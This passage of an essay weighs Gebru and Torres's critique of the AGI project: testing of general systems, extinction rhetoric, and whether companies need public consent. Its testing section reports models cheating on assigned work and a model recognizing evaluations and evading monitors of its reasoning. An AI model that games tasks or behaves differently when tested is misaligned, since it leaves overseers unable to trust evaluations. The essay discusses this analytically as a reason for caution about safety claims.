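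Another difficulty is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. Galton also introduced the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. Researchers who measure racial bias in software routinely use those ideas, and Galton's motives do not make their results wrong. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same kind of history to Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to twentieth-century theological debates about determinism and the millennium. Even if that genealogy is right, we can't judge from it whether they are correct.

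Gebru and Torres partly avoid the fallacy, because they allege that the discriminatory attitudes persist. Thirty-year-old emails show what some individuals thought. PELTIV is stronger evidence, because an organisation that channels talent and money was trying out a score for people's worth to the future, and gave low scores to those who worked on poverty or climate change. People given low scores have a grievance whether or not AGI turns out well. The complaint about legitimacy does not depend on the eugenics. If a small circle of founders and funders set a goal that would change everyone's life, their authority to do so would be just as doubtful whatever their intellectual predecessors believed.

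### The trouble with testing a system for everything

Gebru and Torres call a system unscoped if its builders have not defined the tasks it is for. A hospital program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, by contrast, has a defined task. The hospital can specify which machines and patients the program must handle, run it on a few thousand images that specialists have already diagnosed, and count the missed cases and false alarms. If nobody has tested it on children, the hospital can forbid using it on them.

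The other program answers whatever the staff type. One doctor asks about a drug dose, another wants a letter to an insurer, and a nurse wants advice on calming a frightened relative. No list of test cases can cover everything they might ask, and a single error rate would mean little across such different jobs. Even if historians disproved every link between Galton and Goertzel, the hospital would still not know what to test, because the problem is the same whether the designers were inspired by eugenics, science fiction or the prospect of selling subscriptions.

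Definitions of AGI do not supply the missing information. *Unsocial Intelligence* collects several of them. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Each of these three sets a target for success, but none specifies the conditions under which a system must work or the failures it must avoid, which an engineer also needs to know.

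Without a specification to test against, evaluators in 2026 test models on samples of tasks. METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best public models, that is now up to 27 hours on its new tasks with checkable answers. This is a good way to track capability, but the hospital is more interested in the half of the attempts that fail. Gray Swan, a security startup, looks for one type of failure, cheating on assigned work, in 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. That difference is large enough that buyers should take it into account, so general models can be tested to some extent. But a low rate in 25 scenarios is only weak evidence of how a model will behave in a setting unlike any of them.

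The usual tests can overstate a model's reliability, even on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 percent.

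A more serious problem arises when a model can detect that it is being tested, because testing assumes that behavior in the test is a fair sample of behavior in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, adding more tests of the same kind won't help much.

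This supports Gebru and Torres's distrust of safety claims, though a defined purpose would not entirely solve the problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars had a clear purpose and a legal limit on emissions, but their software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The X-ray program is easier to trust because its job is narrow and because it is too simple to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A capable agent with an equally narrow job could still make that distinction.

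Developers have two other replies. They can apply a scope later, when a general model goes into a particular product. A bank that uses the model only to sort customers' emails into eight categories can test it much as the hospital tests its X-ray program. Developers can also monitor a model and restrict its access to other systems, which limits the damage even if its training has failed. Both methods are valuable, but the first doesn't cover general chatbots, which companies sell for almost any purpose, and the second depends on monitors that the model may learn to evade.

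Society already relies on people, who are general agents that nobody has tested on every task. A hospital hires a doctor based on exams, references and a period of supervision. It can do so partly because doctors resemble one another in ways familiar from thousands of years of experience, and partly because a negligent doctor can lose their license or be sued. A model can't be penalized in these ways, so the company that built it or the hospital that deployed it must be responsible.

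Building only well-scoped systems would also inconvenience users. A person who uses one model to draft a contract, fix a spreadsheet and translate a letter would need three products, and for many unusual tasks nobody would build one. The engineering argument is therefore most convincing as a limit on claims and uses, because no company can currently certify a general model as safe for everything, and a hospital or police force should not act as if one had. It is less convincing as a reason to stop making general models for low-stakes work. Some of the necessary practices would apply to both kinds of system. Gebru complained to Scientific American in June 2026 that developers neglect basic ones, such as documenting their data and keeping test questions out of it.

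### Extinction warnings and present harms

Gebru and Torres also argue that the language of AGI helps companies avoid blame. If a company describes its software as something like a person, the public may forget who built it and who profits. A company can also describe its pursuit of AGI as a safety project and so pose as the guardian of humanity's future while, in their view, selling unsafe products and centralising power.

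Gebru repeated the charge in several interviews in the autumn of 2026, including one with WIRED in September. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were marketing faulty systems as superintelligent and lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

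Events that week gave her an example. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that two days before the interview, President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Voluntary standards suit companies, which can drop them without a legal penalty, but it is less clear that fear of extinction produced these. In the remarks Goodman's program broadcast, Trump praised the executives' brilliance and promised to keep America's lead, which is much closer to the geopolitical argument AI Now described in 2023.

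Richard Seymour instead emphasises sales, arguing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. Emily Bender, Gebru's co-author on the "stochastic parrots" paper, says in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) that the companies' claims of power distract from environmental destruction and exploited labor.

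Gebru told Duran that companies were amplifying the rhetoric before their stock market listings and were also using it as an excuse not to list. If both listing and not listing confirm a sales motive, neither is good evidence for it. The sales theory also fits some speakers badly. Yudkowsky demands an indefinite halt, which gives him nothing to sell to investors. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks this scenario is absurd and that the constant attention to it has made matters worse. But he also credits Coxon with showing what people inside the labs really think, which suggests that at least some of the fear is sincere.

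Alex Turner, who replied to Gebru's WIRED interview, says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, even though he ranks the risk of extinction higher. If worry about extinction crowded out other concerns, he would have been unlikely to give up his job over a military use of AI that has nothing to do with superintelligence. But one researcher's decision doesn't show whether that worry crowds out other concerns in public debate.

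Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate social harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

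These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that extinction warnings distract the public. They are weaker evidence about whether the warnings distract legislators with limited time or companies that decide which safety research to fund. Companies already prioritize alignment over bias in their safety research, and a shortage of money or staff can force a choice between the two that survey respondents don't face.

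The motive behind a warning also does not settle whether the danger exists, just as Galton's motives do not settle the value of correlation. An executive may exaggerate a real risk for profit. The critics can reasonably demand that a company answer for what its products do now, even if it is concerned about the future. A court can award damages to a worker whom hiring software wrongly rejected without first deciding whether AI could end the human race.

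## Whether companies may pursue AGI without public consent

Courts can compensate people after a company has harmed them. Some critics also want companies to get the public's permission before they try to build AGI at all. None of them sets the argument out formally, but their writings together support this version:

1. A decision that imposes large risks and changes on everyone needs authorisation from the people affected, or from their representatives.
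2. Pursuing AGI is such a decision.
3. Markets, company governance and existing law have not supplied that authorisation.
4. The pursuit of AGI therefore lacks legitimacy.

The conclusion could be true even if AGI turned out well, because it concerns who may take the decision, which is Lazar's "who" question.

### Torres's fertilizer company

Torres (2026) makes the most direct case for consent in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres considers it a form of tyranny to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without people's consent. Torres imagines a Toronto fertilizer company whose chief executive announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, yet executives who speak of even greater dangers from AI continue to build it. Torres cites one estimate of a 20 percent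 chance that everyone will die, and quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis calling the likelihood "probably non-negligible".

This argument depends on what the executives believe, so Torres doesn't have to show that 20 percent is the right figure. Someone who fires a gun at a crowd, believing the gun is loaded, does wrong even if it is empty. But the charge doesn't apply to executives who sincerely believe the risk is small.

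Torres also wants people of every nation, tribe, religion and political ideology to take part in the design from the start. Nobody could meet that standard, and no vaccine or constitution has met it. If every group had a veto, one group could block a treaty restricting AI as easily as it could block a new model. A more workable demand is for representative institutions that can refuse permission on the public's behalf.

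### How the goal of AGI escapes debate

No legislature has voted on whether companies may pursue AGI. The AI Now Institute offers an explanation in a chapter of its 2025 report, where it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Companies present AGI as so powerful that it will solve almost any problem, which makes the drawbacks of pursuing it look small. For example, Eric Schmidt dismissed the climate damage from data centers by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. AI Now interprets this as meaning that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

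Companies also present AGI as inevitable, arguing that another firm will build it if they don't, and this gives governments an excuse to wait. It also makes nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms, look like bystanders rather than people with relevant expertise. Public silence is poor evidence of consent partly because people seldom object to what they think nobody can stop.

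Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, ask who gets to shape the goals of research and what makes a goal legitimate. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, of which four matter most here:

- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it includes political or ethical choices, such as which abilities count as intelligence.
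- **Goal lottery:** incentives or luck lead people to adopt a goal that has too little merit. One example is OpenAI's definition of AGI by economically valuable work.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for.
- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.

The illusion of consensus also complicates any public decision, because it is unclear what the public would be approving. AI Now reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A voter might welcome a system that cures diseases but see no reason to authorise one defined by its profits. Legislators could avoid the problem by deciding on specific capabilities or uses instead of "AGI".

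Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more specific goals, pursuing a wider range of approaches, and including more disciplines and communities. This would give many more people a say in choosing goals, but it would not be democratic authorisation, because researchers, like companies, do not answer to voters.

### What the law has authorised

Companies can reply that in a free society they may do whatever the legislature has not forbidden. Nobody voted on the printing press or the personal computer, though both changed how almost everyone lives. If every invention with large effects needed public approval, majorities could block useful ones out of fear or habit.

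This reply succeeds against a demand for consent to any change at all, but it is weaker when a change risks serious and irreversible harm to people who never agreed to it. Governments license nuclear reactors and new drugs in advance because compensation may come too late. The first premise is therefore easier to defend if it covers only such risks, and executives who warn that AGI could cause extinction can hardly deny that it poses one.

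Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 US states had introduced AI legislation that year and that 38 had adopted transparency and safety measures. But a disclosure rule is at most an indirect answer to whether a company should build AGI, even if, as a defender of the companies could say, these legislators knew about the pursuit of AGI and gave a kind of permission by choosing to regulate it lightly.

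In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that provides for a 30-day review period. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details of a supposedly voluntary system. Voters can't judge the review while its terms are secret. The article also cites Dave Kasten, who considered the review period a reasonable compromise but pointed out that Anthropic had released its Mythos model internally about a month before the government knew of it. Officials can't review a model until they know it exists.

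Gebru doubts that the companies want effective rules. She told Democracy Now! that their lobbying for self-regulation was "regulatory capture". Her account fits KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026), which describes founders and venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week as ebullient about the White House's hands-off approach. Amodei is a partial exception. He has said that he is uncomfortable with companies regulating themselves and, according to Fortune, told an interviewer that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". He still joined the other executives at the White House for the voluntary standards.

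Gebru prefers liability under existing laws, which suits harms that a court can compensate. Torres wants the public to decide beforehand whether companies may pursue AGI, an approach better suited to harms that nobody could repair.

### What a billion users have agreed to

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them chose to. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. These are real forms of control, because the labs could not fund their next models for long if users stopped paying.

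A person who accepts a chatbot's terms to write a letter does not thereby consent to the development of superintelligence. Customers who object to that goal can switch labs, but switching does little to express their objection because the leading labs all pursue more general and more capable systems.

Popularity does affect what a government may do in response. A ban would also affect everyone, including patients who might have benefited from a discovery. The critics' first premise therefore implies that a decision to stop needs authorisation as much as a decision to proceed. A legislature could give that authorisation, but a small group of activists could not.

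### Rivals and governments

Companies also argue that if one lab or country held back, another would take the lead. Current Affairs calls Amodei's version of this argument, in which democracies are locked in battle with autocracies, childlike and Manichean. That is too dismissive, because if American labs stopped and Chinese labs continued, people everywhere would still live with the results, and most of them would have even less influence over the decision.

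Still, a rival is a reason for somebody to keep building, but it does not settle who should decide. When a foreign navy grows, an elected government, not a shipyard, judges the threat and orders the ships. The companies could likewise ask legislatures to authorise a race, or governments to negotiate a mutual limit. Lazar allows that a grave emergency might excuse a lack of authority, but the firms that declare this emergency also profit from it.

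A government that ran the only AGI project would control the army, the police and the most capable AI at once. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post prompted by a discussion with Altman, attributes the success of the United States to checks and balances and questions whether centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. Some critics of the companies also worry about government control. An article in Common Dreams objects that the labs "are not democratic institutions", but also warns that an AI perfectly responsive to a dictator or an intelligence agency could be profoundly misaligned with humanity's needs.

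This is a strong objection to state ownership of AGI, but it applies less to requiring companies to get public permission. An aviation regulator, for example, can ground an airliner without owning an airline. An administration could use licensing to favor companies that do what it wants, so licensing decisions would need published rules and review by courts.

### Who could overrule Anthropic's leaders

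Some labs have tried to build public-spirited control into their corporate structure. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing to go public creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

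Anthropic's founders own far less than half of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that their stakes are roughly equal and fairly modest, so without special shares they would have had only a limited say after the listing. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing their voting power. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

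If Anthropic's board decided to train a model that most of the public considered too dangerous, outside shareholders could not outvote the founders, even together. The trustees could replace a majority of the directors, which is a substantial check. Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from financial interest, so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside stockholders'. They could therefore stop a decision the directors made purely for profit.

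The public, however, doesn't choose the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the body as a "purpose trust", which trustees run for a purpose rather than for the benefit of particular people. In an ordinary trust, a beneficiary can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. Here the intended beneficiary is humanity, whose members have no comparable role. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

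Many democracies accept independent central banks, whose governors are unelected and protected from political pressure, because a legislature created the bank and can rewrite its mandate. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its trust's mandate itself, and only a government could overrule the founders and the trustees together. The trust may well improve how the company uses its power, but it doesn't give the company a public right to that power.

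### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders now accept much of the critics' second premise. In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would need safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reasoning that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They say they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control.

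Limiting AI models requires a way to measure them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Their technical exchange is useful, but it concerns a limit meant to protect humanity, and both men work for companies that the limit would restrain.

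If the labs set a limit that most people considered too high, nobody outside the agreement could lower it without new legislation. A lab that considered it too low could refuse to join, or leave later. As with OpenAI's safety cases, real accountability would require a public body that could refuse permission.

Governments can intervene in some ways. Competition law often restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the labs might need official approval for such an agreement, and officials could attach conditions. In October 2025, OpenAI also made an agreement about its corporate structure with state attorneys general, who answer to the public in a way that trustees don't. But one expert told Fortune that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

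### The midterms and the bill to ban superintelligence

Voters had a chance to influence these questions in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Duran called the result "a crushing blow to Silicon Valley’s dreams of eternal dominance". Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well.

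The cautious reading is more convincing. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills blamed on data centers. A vote against higher electricity bills is little evidence of what the voter thinks about superintelligence. However, elections rarely settle a single issue, and representatives gain the authority to decide many questions that voters never considered separately. The midterms gave the new Congress authority to act on AI, but no mandate for a particular policy.

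In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that it would criminalise today's AI. If so, the bill would take away products people already use in order to prevent superintelligence, which does not yet exist. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

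The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. A strong law would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Even so, the bill weakens the claim that nobody can stop the race, because it shows legislators what a decision to stop would look like. If Congress debated such a ban and rejected it, the companies would have a better claim to authorisation than they have now. That claim would still cover only Americans, since people in other countries would bear the same risks without having had a vote.

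Some people in AI policy are uneasy about public involvement of this kind. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Anton Leicht's warning that advocates who draw public attention to AI may awaken forces they cannot control. Alexander McCoy replied that there is an "anti-politics" in AI circles, a lack of faith in democracy and in ordinary people's understanding of their own interests. Leicht may be right about the quality of the resulting laws. But if the objection is that nobody authorised the companies to pursue AGI, giving control to experts without the voters' consent would not answer it.

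### If the technology is not hype

Several of these critics also say AI is much less capable than its makers claim. Gebru told Duran that she has to keep telling the press that "magical machine gods don't exist". AI Now wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now also dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, as covering only closed-ended questions.

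More recent evidence counts against them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on its measure of task length, and that this figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, which partly answers AI Now's complaint about closed-ended questions.

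METR's tasks mostly involve software, so its results don't show that a model can do a nurse's job or that AGI will arrive on any given date. Skepticism about particular promises is still reasonable, but "shallow" is no longer an accurate general description of the technology.

The argument for consent does not depend on the claim that AGI is hype, and in some ways conflicts with it. Pursuing AGI could do harm even if AGI were a fantasy. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, but argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI stocks still bear the risks of a downturn. These are good reasons for financial and environmental regulation, which governments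 also apply to railways and property developers, but not for treating a research goal as a decision about humanity's future.

That larger claim depends on systems that can transform work, security or politics, and METR's results make such systems more plausible. Critics who accept the results can't dismiss the companies as easily, but they have a better reason to demand a public decision. The companies are misleading investors and the public if they are exaggerating, and if they are right, they are making a decision for everyone.

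Rapid progress also leaves less time to obtain consent. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold in a year, and a legislature can easily take a year to pass one law.
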